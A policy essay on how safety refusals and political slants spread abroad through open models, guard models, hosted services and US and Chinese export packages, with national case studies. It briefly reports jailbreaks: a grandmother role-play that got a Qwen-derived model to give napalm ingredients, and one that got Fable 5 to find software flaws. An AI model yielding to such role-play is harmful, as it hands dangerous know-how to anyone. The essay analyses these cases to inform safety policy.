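Whether a norm survives adaptation probably depends most on how it got into the model. A stock refusal is a single behaviour, so an adopter can train it away with examples of answering. A slant is harder to target because it affects answers on hundreds of subjects, and some of it may come from the text the model first learned from. Most safety training today resembles the stock refusal. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues built, which never learned much about biological weapons, are closer to the slant in this respect, and they too held up far better under further training.

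The comparison is imperfect because adaptation abroad favours safety refusals over Chinese political rules. An adopter who trains a model on Japanese newspapers or American chat data is adding text that contradicts the Chinese government, but almost no ordinary text argues for helping people make weapons. If the added data includes another chatbot's answers, it may also contain new safety refusals, but it is unlikely to contain new praise for the Party.

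Direct evidence on whether a single derivative inherits both political rules and safety refusals is scarce. CTGT didn't test safety refusals. Colville and colleagues tried a simple jailbreak on Abeja's model, asking it to play the user's grandmother, and it listed the ingredients of napalm. Equally simple jailbreaks had worked on its parent, Qwen2.5, in English but not in Chinese. Alibaba had apparently put more work into refusals in the language of its home market, where it has to pass the tests. In this case, the political line reached Japan along with the parent's weak safeguards.

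That complicates the argument between those who trust exports and those who trust agreements. The political line reached Japanese users without a treaty or a decision by a Japanese regulator, as the export camp would predict. But developers probably put it in the weights because a binding Chinese law, with numerical pass marks, gave them a strong reason to. A country that exports popular models could likewise use domestic law to make them refuse requests about weapons, and some of the effect would reach adopters abroad who had never heard of the law.

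## Safety tools bundled with a model, a hosted service or an export package

Besides sending a model and its paperwork abroad, a supplier can publish filtering tools alongside the weights, run the model as a service on its own machines, or sell a package that includes chips, a data centre and finished applications. The supplier has almost no control over tools that people download, but a great deal over a service it runs itself. Its control over a package depends mostly on who operates the data centre.

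### Guard models and system prompts

Suppose the health ministry adds a guard model to its nurses' assistant. When a nurse types a question, the ministry's software sends it to the guard model with a list of forbidden subjects. The guard model returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" and names the category. It supplies only the label, and the ministry's programmers decide whether the software then passes the question on, shows a warning or blocks it. The software can check the assistant's answer in the same way.

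Meta (Llama Guard), Google (ShieldGemma), OpenAI (gpt-oss-safeguard) and Alibaba (Qwen3Guard) publish guard models that anyone can download. OpenAI's model applies a policy that the adopter writes, which suits a ministry with its own rules. It reasons about the policy before giving a verdict, which makes each check slower and more expensive.

Training the assistant on nurses' questions can accidentally weaken its default refusals, but not a guard model, which is a separate model. However, the ministry has to install the guard model and pay to run it, and can choose to leave it out.

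A recommended system prompt, the set of instructions that the software places before every conversation, is even easier to discard. It might tell the assistant to send questions about children's doses to a doctor. Anyone at the ministry with access to the software can rewrite it in a minute, and users may try to talk the model out of following it.

There is no good count of how many adopters use these tools. A guard model on a private server leaves no public trace, and a download may only mean that a researcher ran a benchmark. A model card can recommend guardrails but doesn't show whether users added them.

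### Two hazard lists

Meta published the first Llama Guard in 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen team followed with its own guard model, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Both come with a list of hazards and a short definition of each. Llama Guard 3 has fourteen categories and Qwen3Guard has nine, and they differ in which hazards get their own category.

| Subject | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard |
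|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | A category of their own | Part of "Violent", with all other weapons |
| Sexual exploitation of children | A category of its own | Not named in the definition of sexual content |
| Medical, legal and financial advice | A category of its own | No category |
| Politics | False information about how elections work | False information about government actions, historical events or public figures |
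| Attempts to override the system prompt | No category | A category of its own, for users' messages only |

Llama Guard's category for medical advice could interfere with the nurses' assistant, so the ministry would probably delete it from the list. Qwen3Guard has no such category, but its "Politically Sensitive Topics" category covers far more than Meta's category for elections.

The written definition of the political category covers only deliberate falsehoods that are "demonstrably untrue", but applying it means deciding what is true about a historical event. The Qwen team had several Qwen models vote on how to label the training examples, using a small human-labelled set as a reference. The guard model may therefore have learned some of the political slant that Colville and colleagues found in Qwen itself.

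Qwen3Guard also has a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context. An adopter can run the guard in strict mode, which treats such content as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe. This lets the ministry choose how cautious to be, but only within Alibaba's categories.

### How well guard models work, and in which languages

Researchers usually score guard models by F1, which combines the share of dangerous prompts that the guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, and the guard flags 120, of which 80 really are dangerous. It has caught 80% of the dangerous prompts, and 67% of its alarms were correct:

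F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67) = 0.73

The Qwen team reports an average F1 of 90.0 (out of 100) for its largest guard on seven sets of English prompts, compared with 79.4 for Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 70.4 for Google's smaller ShieldGemma. But the team used whichever mode scored better on each test, and an adopter has to choose one mode in advance. In either mode alone, the average is about 86, which is still higher than both but slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival built on an earlier Qwen model.

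Switching modes changes some scores greatly. On one set of prompts, the largest guard scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. Evidently the tests' makers disagree about how much to forbid, so a high score partly means that the guard's maker and the test's maker agree on what to forbid.

Language coverage is another weakness. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that ShieldGemma was trained mainly on English and that Llama Guard supports eight languages. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but Chinese and English make up almost half of its safety training data, and thirteen languages make up 94%. If the ministry's national language is not among the thirteen, the guard will have been trained on few or no safety examples in it. Its performance would then depend on how well the underlying Qwen model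 handles the language, and the ministry should test this before relying on the guard.

Problems can arise even in a language that a guard supports. Chu and colleagues, at the laboratories of Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom, point out that one Mandarin word usually means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan and often "wife" elsewhere. They also expect people in Singapore and Taiwan to disagree about which questions on same-sex marriage a guard should flag.

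One Taiwanese guard is a version of Llama Guard 3 trained further on about 16,000 prompts, mostly real ones from a local chatbot and a popular bulletin board. Its F1 on Taiwanese prompts was 0.289 higher than the original's. It also raised 94.9% fewer false alarms than the strongest rival tested, or about 2 per 1,000 harmless prompts instead of 39. Political vocabulary was one of the main causes of errors in the existing guards. Of 21 false alarms from Qwen3Guard, 18 were on political topics.

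The new guard had an advantage in this comparison because its training and test prompts came from the same sources. The test set also contained only about 130 unsafe prompts, and a "decensored" AI model had written about half of the unsafe prompts in the full collection. (The team chose such a model because an ordinary one might have refused, so models of the kind 10a Labs counted can have legitimate uses.) But the improvement in F1 is large enough that a fairer test would probably still show some of it.

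Chu and colleagues based their hazard categories on Meta's and retrained the guard to change what it classifies under them. They did this on a single workstation, so a health ministry could probably afford it. Their stated aim was to let regions set their own standards instead of "accepting boundaries imposed by dominant languages".

### Hosted access: filters the adopter can't remove

With hosted access, the supplier's filters run on the supplier's machines, so customers abroad get them whether they want them or not. The supplier can also monitor use, close an account or exclude a country. This makes hosted access the most dependable way to export a norm, for as long as the adopter keeps using the service and the supplier keeps enforcing the norm.

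Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company protected its model Fable 5. Its own staff, American and British government testers and private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to get around the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic expected that someone eventually would, so it also monitored use to detect and stop attacks. It required customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks. If the ministry used such a service, its nurses' questions would stay on a foreign company's servers for a month.

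The statement mainly announced a shutdown. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30, and access returned the next day.

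The letter containing the order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak that got Fable to find software flaws. The company replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Since the government's evidence is not public, outsiders can't judge whether the order was justified.

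The order cut off users in every country where Anthropic had customers. An order like this could not have worked on an open-weight model, because existing copies would have kept running. But neither the customers nor Anthropic had chosen the rule being enforced. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe models if the legal process was transparent, and said this order did not meet that standard.

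The US government was also involved in the terms of Fable's return. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports the Commerce Secretary's statement that the government had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The norms that reach a foreign customer through a hosted service may therefore come from the supplier's government as well as the supplier. Chinese political rules reached Japan in a similar way, but through model weights, so Beijing cannot change them with a later order.

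### The American export package

The American AI Exports Program goes further than hosted access by helping companies sell everything from chips to applications together. It carries out Executive Order 14320, which President Trump issued in July 2025. *Promoting the Stack*, an analysis by the American think tank IAPS, quotes Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on the reasoning behind the program. Kratsios said that foreign governments, particularly in poorer countries, struggled to sort through the American industry's many products, while Chinese companies sold ready-to-use packages.

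The Commerce Department received 78 proposals from April to June 2026. Officials said this exceeded expectations, but former officials told Politico they had expected far more, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) by GPPi, a Berlin think tank. In November the department selected 33 groups of companies, led by 19 firms including Microsoft and IBM. By then it was calling the scheme the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence". IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) notes that selected groups get government support but not a contract. American diplomats offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and the sellers get faster export reviews and help with finance.

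The conditions appear in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A "country of concern" is one listed in American defence law, and in practice the main target is China.

| Layer of the package | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers and cloud | Normally at least 51% American by value |
| Data tools | No supplier from, or controlled by, a country of concern |
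| Models | Normally an owner that is at least 51% American, and no open-weight models from a country of concern |
| Security | A description of privacy and security measures, and of the cybersecurity standards they meet |
| Applications | No supplier from, or controlled by, a country of concern |

These conditions concern supply and security. The security layer covers "the integrity of the AI models, data, and underlying infrastructure", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*. That protects the system from attackers, whereas most safety norms are meant to protect people from what the system does. The call doesn't require refusal rates, tests for dangerous knowledge or a model card, so a package could meet every written condition even if its model answered any question it was given.

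Officials could still ask for more, because the selection criteria include "other risk-mitigation considerations", which is vague enough to cover refusals. A seller can also put a guard model in the security layer. Most buyers will probably also get whatever safeguards the American developers already build into their products. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports, for example, that Salesforce's package runs its AI agents on its own models and other companies'. In that case the safeguards come from the companies' own practices, and the government helps sell the products more widely.

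In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports* (2026), William Kimmitt, the official in charge, hoped that the world would build on "American technology, standards, and values". The call for proposals sets detailed conditions for the technology and names some cybersecurity standards, but it doesn't define the values.

IAPS makes the best argument that the packages improve safety. If American chips run only American models for applications agreed in advance, there is much less room for misuse. However, the call allows a buyer to take only some of the layers. Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal without offering a full package.

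The American government firmly exports one kind of norm, about who may use the technology, and attaches it mainly to chips. In November the Commerce Department agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, two thirds of them for data centres run by American companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) lists the conditions as physical security, control of remote access, and checks on customers' identity. The department will monitor compliance continuously, which is more than anyone who releases a model does for the use restrictions in its licence.

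The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued the same month, applies similar checks more widely. It restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and requires those data centres to investigate their customers. It also introduces licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that report on their shipments, so an American operator in Brazil can get chips more easily than a Brazilian one. None of these rules covers what a model should refuse to do for a customer who passes the checks.

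### China's offers

China has no single programme like the American one. *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road*, from DFRLab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes a loose framework in which Beijing sets priorities, companies arrange the deals and state banks often help finance them. The companies increasingly sell networks, cloud services, applications and governance frameworks together, including "AI-in-a-box" products for places with little computing power.

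Training is a large part of the offer. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. It also launched an Arabic language model along with a cloud region in Egypt. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a United Nations conference in Geneva in July 2026 where Chinese officials and executives told ministers from countries including Pakistan and Zambia how open models could help their economies. A week later, Xi Jinping promised to help align global rules through a new China-led body, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

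None of these accounts describes a condition about testing or refusals. DFRLab does say that the bundle includes governance frameworks and that China promotes a digital order with more state control. A ministry might learn some safety practices from Huawei's courses, but it might also learn surveillance, which DFRLab lists among the persistent concerns about Chinese exports. Without the course materials, it is impossible to know which is more likely. Capelouto also cites the China analyst Kyle Chan, who thinks China's AI diplomacy has little substance.

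Neither government seems to make safe model behaviour a condition of its offer. The American call excludes Chinese models regardless of which requests they refuse, and Chinese diplomats present their models as free of political conditions.

### Do free weights sell the rest of the package?

Releasing an open-weight model gives the developer little control, but it might lead adopters to buy services that give the supplier more. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China is repeating what it did with telecoms equipment. Huawei sold networks on cheap state credit, and many became too embedded to remove easily. The US Congress first provided $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from the country's rural networks, but the approved costs later grew to almost $5 billion. With AI, Sharma writes, the weights are free, but an adopter still needs chips, cloud services and trained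 engineers. If Chinese companies supply those as well, switching suppliers becomes more expensive every year. The adopter also depends on the supplier for the next model, since an old one soon falls behind.

She has some evidence that companies intend this. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a data format designed for future Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its 2026 model running on the day it came out. Alibaba uses Qwen to attract customers to its cloud business. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement, and the company's revenue from hosted access has reportedly tripled since the release. That increase is consistent with free weights selling services, but a strong new model would bring in paying customers even if its weights weren't free.

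Adopters' choices so far mostly don't fit the argument. Sharma herself calls the dependency "shallow", because a ministry can still retrain on an American model within months. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. Developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models have deliberately used both Chinese and American base models, and African projects rely heavily on American cloud services.

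Tanzania's experience suggests that buying one layer of technology from China does not necessarily lead to buying the next. Chinese companies built its national fibre network with Chinese state loans, but the head of its technology commission told Capelouto that America "leads the pack" in AI. He is developing a national model that start-ups can build on either American or Chinese models. Cameroon is running a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe.

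Evidence from South Korea supports the same conclusion. Its developers build heavily on Chinese models, but no company in the Rockbridge survey reported using Chinese AI services. South Korea is rich and has alternatives, though, so the same may not be true of poorer countries, which are Sharma's main concern.

Malaysia's case is less clear. In 2025 its government announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, the combination that Sharma predicts, but withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. The case shows that a government can find such a bundle attractive and still back out when another power objects.

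These examples can't refute a prediction about the next ten years. A proper test would compare similar countries that did and didn't adopt Chinese weights early, and check whether the early adopters later bought more Chinese cloud services and chips. Nobody seems to have done this. For now, Sharma's argument better describes what Chinese companies hope for than what adopters are doing.

If she is right, it would matter considerably for safety norms. An adopter that moved from its own copy of Qwen to Alibaba's cloud would again be using a service that Alibaba can filter, monitor and end. A Chinese supplier could then enforce rules abroad, as Anthropic did, and the Chinese government could order it to do so.

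### What adopters object to

Many adopters dislike having somebody else's rules in a system they depend on, and dislike even more that the supplier can change those rules or end the service. Capelouto reports that the June shutdown caused massive disruption for companies and governments outside the United States and strengthened the desire to be independent of American technology. GPPi expects any American administration to use access to the best models as "a carrot and stick", and warns that the export program could give Washington another bargaining chip in trade talks.

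Chip policy has been just as changeable. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule limiting how many advanced chips most countries could buy, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it never enforced the rule, but a government planning a data centre that spring would still have had to take it into account. Relying on China is no safer if, as Sharma reports, Beijing is considering export controls on the weights of its companies' most advanced models.

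Suppliers can fairly answer that a norm is only advice if nobody can enforce it. The power to cut off access let Washington shut out foreign users for a disputed reason, but it also lets Anthropic stop someone who is using its model to attack a hospital. An adopter that wants protection from such attackers has to accept some risk of being shut out for a disputed reason itself. Powerful governments can have the same complaint as weak ones, as when the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits on how it could use Claude.

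The objection is strongest where adopters had no say in the rules. Taiwan's engineers had the weights of a guard model, so they could correct its errors about local politics. With a hosted filter, they could only have complained to the company. A hosted service could offer much the same freedom by letting customers adjust the less dangerous categories while keeping a few fixed, such as help with biological weapons.

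An adopter worried about losing access to a model can keep a second one in reserve, as Hugging Face in effect did when it turned to a Chinese model during the attack on its systems. The health ministry's staff would then have to test two sets of default refusals, trained by different companies under different laws. A guard model on the ministry's own servers, with a hazard list written by its clinicians, would work with either model.

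## National models built on foreign bases: what adopters kept, dropped and replaced

A government that wants its own model has more money than most people who modify models, and firmer views on what a chatbot should tell citizens. If any adopter deliberately keeps or replaces a foreign company's safety norms, a government is a likely candidate.

### Which bases governments choose

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of sovereign AI projects outside the United States and China. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* counts a project if a government backs it, ties it to national strategy and puts substantial public money into domestic computing, models or data. By June 2026 the index had 185 projects, about 63 of which involved building or adapting a model. Only 25 of those had an identified base model, and 14 of the 25 used Meta's Llama.

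American companies supply three fifths of the foreign base models, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Chinese base models were rarely used before 2025 but are now used in six countries. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates have used Alibaba's Qwen, and Kazakhstan built its model with help from the Chinese company 01.AI.

Chavez (2026), who co-wrote the index, counted 36 uses of a named base model as of January 2026 in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, including 14 of Llama, seven of France's Mistral, six of Google's Gemma and five of Qwen. The projects built on Llama include Saudi Arabia's ALLaM, Taiwan's TAIDE and Chile's Latam-GPT. The five Qwen projects, from four countries, all adopted it within a single year. Chavez dates Singapore's to 2023, but that is when the programme began, and it adopted Qwen only in 2025.

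On Hugging Face, by contrast, Qwen was the base of 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. The two measures differ partly because the index goes back to 2023, when Llama was the obvious choice, and counts each national project once, however many versions it publishes. Chavez estimates that if Qwen keeps gaining one project every three months, Chinese models could account for roughly a quarter of new national models by the end of 2027.

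Many governments avoid foreign base models because they worry about losing access to them. CNAS says about 40% of model projects train from scratch, though its own count of 21 out of 63 is a third. Models trained from scratch don't inherit refusals from a foreign base, but their makers may still use foreign tests and training data. Developers in other countries can also build on these models. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* collection, for example, includes a version built on Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch.

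A releaser's safety norms can also affect governments by limiting which models they can build on. Chavez reports that Meta's safety review of its Muse Spark model found chemical and biological abilities above the company's "high risk" threshold before any safeguards were applied. Meta's AI chief then said the model was not suitable for open release in its current form. That decision affected every government that hoped to build on Muse Spark, whether or not it would have kept the licence terms or the model's refusals.

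### Singapore: one developer, five suppliers

SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages In One Network) is a family of models from AI Singapore, a national programme. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that Singapore launched its national model effort in December 2023 with S$70 million (about US$51 million).

SEA-LION has been built on several base models. *SEA-LION* (2025) covers version 3, which has one edition based on Llama and another on Gemma. According to *OpenSeal* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026), version 4 has editions based on Gemma 3 and Qwen3, as well as the one based on Apertus. Version 4.5, from May 2026, uses Qwen3.6, and version 4.8, from September, uses NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.

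Model names illustrate how hard it is to tell whether an adopter inherited a practice or just happens to share it. The name of AI Singapore's "Llama-SEA-LION-v3-8B" complies with the rule in Meta's recent licences that a derivative's name must begin with "Llama". But AI Singapore also puts "Qwen" first in the names of its Qwen versions, which Alibaba's permissive licences don't require, so it may just like to name its models after their bases.

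In the model card for *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, AI Singapore lists an MIT licence and says that the model "has not been aligned for safety". It tells developers to do their own safety training and says that nobody tested the model against attempts to get around its safeguards. AI Singapore used the same sentence about alignment in its earlier card for *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL*, which has a different Qwen base, so the wording evidently comes from its own template and not from Alibaba, Qwen's developer.

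AI Singapore probably did no safety work of its own and left Alibaba's in place, although the card, taken literally, suggests that it discarded Alibaba's norms. The developers started from Qwen3.6 and trained it to imitate a larger Qwen model, so the result probably still declines much of what Qwen declines. An adopter couldn't learn that from the card, or how much of Qwen's safety training is left. Singapore's government funded this national model through its National Research Foundation and accepted a release without safety alignment.

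*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence on what survives regional training. It tested how well models sort prompts and answers into safe and harmful. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 83.8 out of 100 on prompts and 75.0 on answers. The SEA-LION version, trained further on about 500 billion tokens, scored 84.2 and 75.7. Llama 3.1 70B, an unrelated model that can serve as a control, scored 83.4 and 73.8, too close to Gemma's scores to calculate a meaningful share of Gemma's ability that SEA-LION kept. The results do show that the ability to recognise harm survived the regional training, but not that the model still refuses harmful requests. Cao and colleagues found that further-trained models often recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway.

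Political answers are easier to trace to the base model. Colville and colleagues tested a Singaporean government-backed model built on Qwen3, probably a version of SEA-LION. It repeated Chinese propaganda in some languages but not in others. Probably no one in Singapore chose that pattern, so this behaviour too seems to have carried over from Qwen3 because no one changed it.

With version 4.8 the developers added a safety test of their own. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports scores on SEA-SafeguardBench, which here measures whether a model can identify culturally inappropriate prompts and answers. A score of 0 means no better than guessing. These are the results for the larger model and its NVIDIA parent:

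| Language | Nemotron 3 Super | SEA-LION v4.8 (120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Filipino | 45.2 | 41.9 |
| Indonesian | 55.2 | 49.3 |
| Malay | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Tamil | 0.0 | 65.6 |
| Thai | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Vietnamese | 47.4 | 47.5 |

The average rose from 28.5 to 40.2, mostly because of Tamil. Without Tamil, it rose from 33.3 to 36.0, and the Filipino and Indonesian scores fell. The smaller SEA-LION v4.8 averaged 29.0, compared with 30.2 for the Nemotron model of the same generation and size. The training data consisted of regional text, reasoning, code and translations, and the report describes no separate safety training, so uneven results are unsurprising.

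AI Singapore published the scores that fell as well as those that rose, while a DeepSeek V4 card included no safety tests. Neither the version 4.5 card nor the version 4.8 report cites a law, a treaty or a public commitment as a reason for the developers' safety choices.

### A regional definition of harm

SEA-SafeguardBench is the most developed local replacement for a releaser's safety test. It has 21,640 prompts and answers in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Native speakers wrote prompts on 1,338 local topics, such as taboos, beliefs and group identity. They also corrected machine translations of 600 examples from three existing English tests.

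Tasawong and colleagues kept the definitions of harm from earlier guard models, including Meta's Llama Guard, and added one requirement, that a text also be culturally appropriate for people in the country concerned "in terms of tradition and regulation". This adds to foreign norms more than it replaces them. Meta's definition of harm reached Singapore through a published paper, and would have done so even if AI Singapore had never used Llama's weights.

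The case for a regional test is strong. Across 20 models, scores on prompts were 5 to 6 points lower in Southeast Asian languages than in English, with Tamil and Burmese the lowest. Translation alone would not fix this, because even in English, Llama Guard 3 8B scored 93.9 on ordinary prompts but 56.7 on prompts that asked for content about things one should not do in a particular country. Part of that gap may arise because fewer prompts in the second set counted as harmful, which lowers this kind of score. Still, an adopter in Jakarta who relied on the first score would be overconfident.

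Members of the same team then built guard models for the region, described in *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026). They considered starting from Alibaba's Qwen3Guard or Google's ShieldGemma but decided against both because "their underlying safety policies are opaque and may introduce unknown biases". They rejected the releasers' safety conventions but kept their general models. The two smaller guards start from Qwen versions of SEA-LION and the largest from Gemma 3.

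The team needed far more labelled examples than people could write, so AI models generated and labelled them. A model judged each example ten times on a five-step scale from safe (0) to harmful (1), and the average decided the label. If four judgements came out at 0.5 and six at 0.75, the average would be

(4 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.75) / 10 = 0.65

which falls just under the 0.66 cut-off for "harmful", so the example would count as "sensitive". The result was 870,000 examples per language. Thirty-two native speakers checked 100 each and found 8% to be poor, most of them in Burmese.

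On the regional test, the largest SEA-Guard scored 79.5 on prompts and 75.2 on answers, compared with 75.1 and 55.2 for ShieldGemma. It remained competitive on general safety tests even though it was trained only on regional material. The comparison favours SEA-Guard because some of the same people built the model and wrote the test. Its norms are also not purely local, since Gemma, Llama and an OpenAI model wrote many of the training answers. Even so, its 20-point lead on answers is large, and a health ministry in Thailand or Indonesia would probably do better with SEA-Guard than with ShieldGemma.

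SEA-Guard also makes the "not aligned for safety" label look less careless, because a developer can reasonably leave safeguards to a separate guard model. However, the version 4.5 card doesn't recommend that adopters install one.

### Whose local norms?

A local norm can serve a government or a majority better than it serves the person asking the question, as the Thai examples in SEA-SafeguardBench show. Tasawong and colleagues explain that insulting Thailand's royal family has legal consequences, while criticising it is legal but offends some people. Their annotators disagreed about such criticism. Texts without a clear majority among annotators got the label "sensitive", and sensitive answers count as harmful in the scoring. A guard model that did well on the test could therefore block lawful criticism of the monarchy.

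NurAI, from the Malaysian company Zetrix, goes much further in replacing norms. According to Colville and colleagues, Zetrix built it on DeepSeek's V3 model, with technical help from DeepSeek, and launched it in August 2025 as the first "Shariah-Aligned" language model. It draws on Islamic scholars from across Southeast Asia and has separate settings for Malaysian, Indonesian and international users. Zetrix had not published the weights, so outsiders could only put questions to the model.

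The replacement norms shaped the answers. When the testers asked in English about Malaysia's and Indonesia's stance on LGBT rights, NurAI emphasised the suffering of LGBT people. In Malay and Indonesian, it urged LGBT people to "turn towards Allah" and reform. When a user who identified as LGBT asked how to protect their rights, it recommended repentance and listed rights to things such as education and healthcare. Malaysia's deputy prime minister praised NurAI at its launch. Many religious users would want a model that answers this way, but a gay teenager in Kuala Lumpur might be safer with DeepSeek's original model.

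NurAI kept Chinese norms alongside the local ones. In Malay and Indonesian, it gave only positive answers about China's international reputation. It also repeated the official Chinese line on Xinjiang, although Malaysians have protested in support of the Uyghurs. Sometimes it combined the two sets of norms. When asked in Malay about supporting Taiwan's democracy, it cited an "Islamic perspective" that recognises the One-China principle. A user would have no way of knowing that part of this religious advice may have come from a model trained to satisfy Chinese regulators.

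Other governments may find such a base convenient. Colville and colleagues tested a model that a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen2.5. This may be K2 Think, which the university MBZUAI and the technology company G42 released in September 2025. Chavez also traces K2 Think to Qwen2.5. When the testers asked about abuses by the UAE in prisons in Yemen, the model gave the facts in English, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable and stressed that the government denied any wrongdoing. Models that Indian companies built on DeepSeek refused to discuss Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record.

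The investor and computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee expects this everywhere, saying in Noema's *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* that "different cultural zones with different values will censor different things". His forecast is plausible, but it makes "replaced by local norms" too broad a category to judge as a whole. A hazard list that native speakers wrote and published, with their disagreements on record, is much easier to defend than an undisclosed change to a model's answers about the government that paid for it.

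### What adopters say they want

Accounts of why developers choose a base model mostly concern money and control. The best recent one for Africa is Munga's article *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. She argues that developers choose models based on affordability, access and agency, and that picking a Chinese model "should not be read as choosing China".

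Her main example is Uganda's Sunflower, a model for Ugandan languages built on Qwen 3. Its developer used Google's Gemma for newer work. Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train but need less computing power to run, fit on phones, and can handle speech as well as text, which matters where many people cannot read. None of these reasons concerns what either model refuses, so the developer moved from a Chinese company's safety training to an American company's more or less by accident.

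Chinese state media give a similar account, with more emphasis on China's merits. In Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026), the Kenyan entrepreneur Sentai Simons says he adapted a Chinese model to about a million legal files for roughly $25,000. He estimates that a commercial service such as Anthropic's Claude would have cost him more than $1 million. 国际在线's *全球媒体聚焦* (2026), from a Chinese state broadcaster, summarises interviews that the New York Times conducted in Kenya, Uganda and elsewhere. The interviewees cared far more about cost, computing requirements, control over data and ease of adaptation than about a model's origin. Chinese companies had also offered free computing credits and hands-on engineering help.

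Both outlets have an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Munga reaches a similar one while urging Washington to compete. A more serious limitation is that developers may have talked about price because interviewers asked about it. Those who never mention safety may assume that any major model has adequate refusals, or they may not care. Control over data is also a kind of safety concern, especially for a clinic or a law firm.

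Singapore chose its base models only partly for their language support. Qwen3 supports 119 languages, and Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM* also promotes free downloads and compressed versions that are cheap to run locally. But Nemotron 3 was an odd choice linguistically. According to *SEA-LION-v4.8*, it breaks Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many pieces as an earlier SEA-LION system did, which makes training on those languages less effective. The same report credits the resulting models jointly to AI Singapore and NVIDIA, so the partnership may have mattered more than language fit.

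This evidence gives mixed support to the idea that exports spread norms. Adopters who choose on price will take whatever safety training comes with the cheapest suitable model, so a supplier can spread its norms without persuading anyone of them. But the same adopters will switch as soon as a cheaper or smaller model appears. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* warns that reliance on open models leaves African developers of AI safety "at the will of model producers". Sunflower and SEA-LION show that an adopter can change producers fairly easily, though it still has to choose from what producers offer.

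### Treaty, local law or neither

The Chinese slant in the Singaporean model is the clearest case here of a norm that travelled without a treaty. Its developers had no evident reason to want it, and it appeared only in some languages, as would be expected if regional training had covered it up unevenly. SEA-SafeguardBench also adopted Meta's definitions of harm without a treaty, because they were useful. No treaty bound the developers who turned down Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma either, so the absence of one doesn't tell us whether an adopter will accept or reject a norm.

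Local law has a visible but indirect role. SEA-SafeguardBench's definition of harm includes the word "regulation", which brought in local law, and Thai law on the monarchy then shaped what annotators thought a model should say. NurAI gave different answers about which country owned a disputed area depending on the language of the question. Colville and colleagues suggest that Zetrix may have tuned the model to obey each country's laws.

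An agreement between governments helped create NurAI. Zetrix and an enterprise owned by the Chinese province of Guangxi set up a joint AI centre in what both presented as a government-to-government arrangement, with 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) from the province. The stated aim was to adapt applications to local cultures and values, but the arrangement seems to have supported a model that carried one government's political rules into another country. An agreement and an export can therefore spread the same norm together, including one that safety advocates would not choose.

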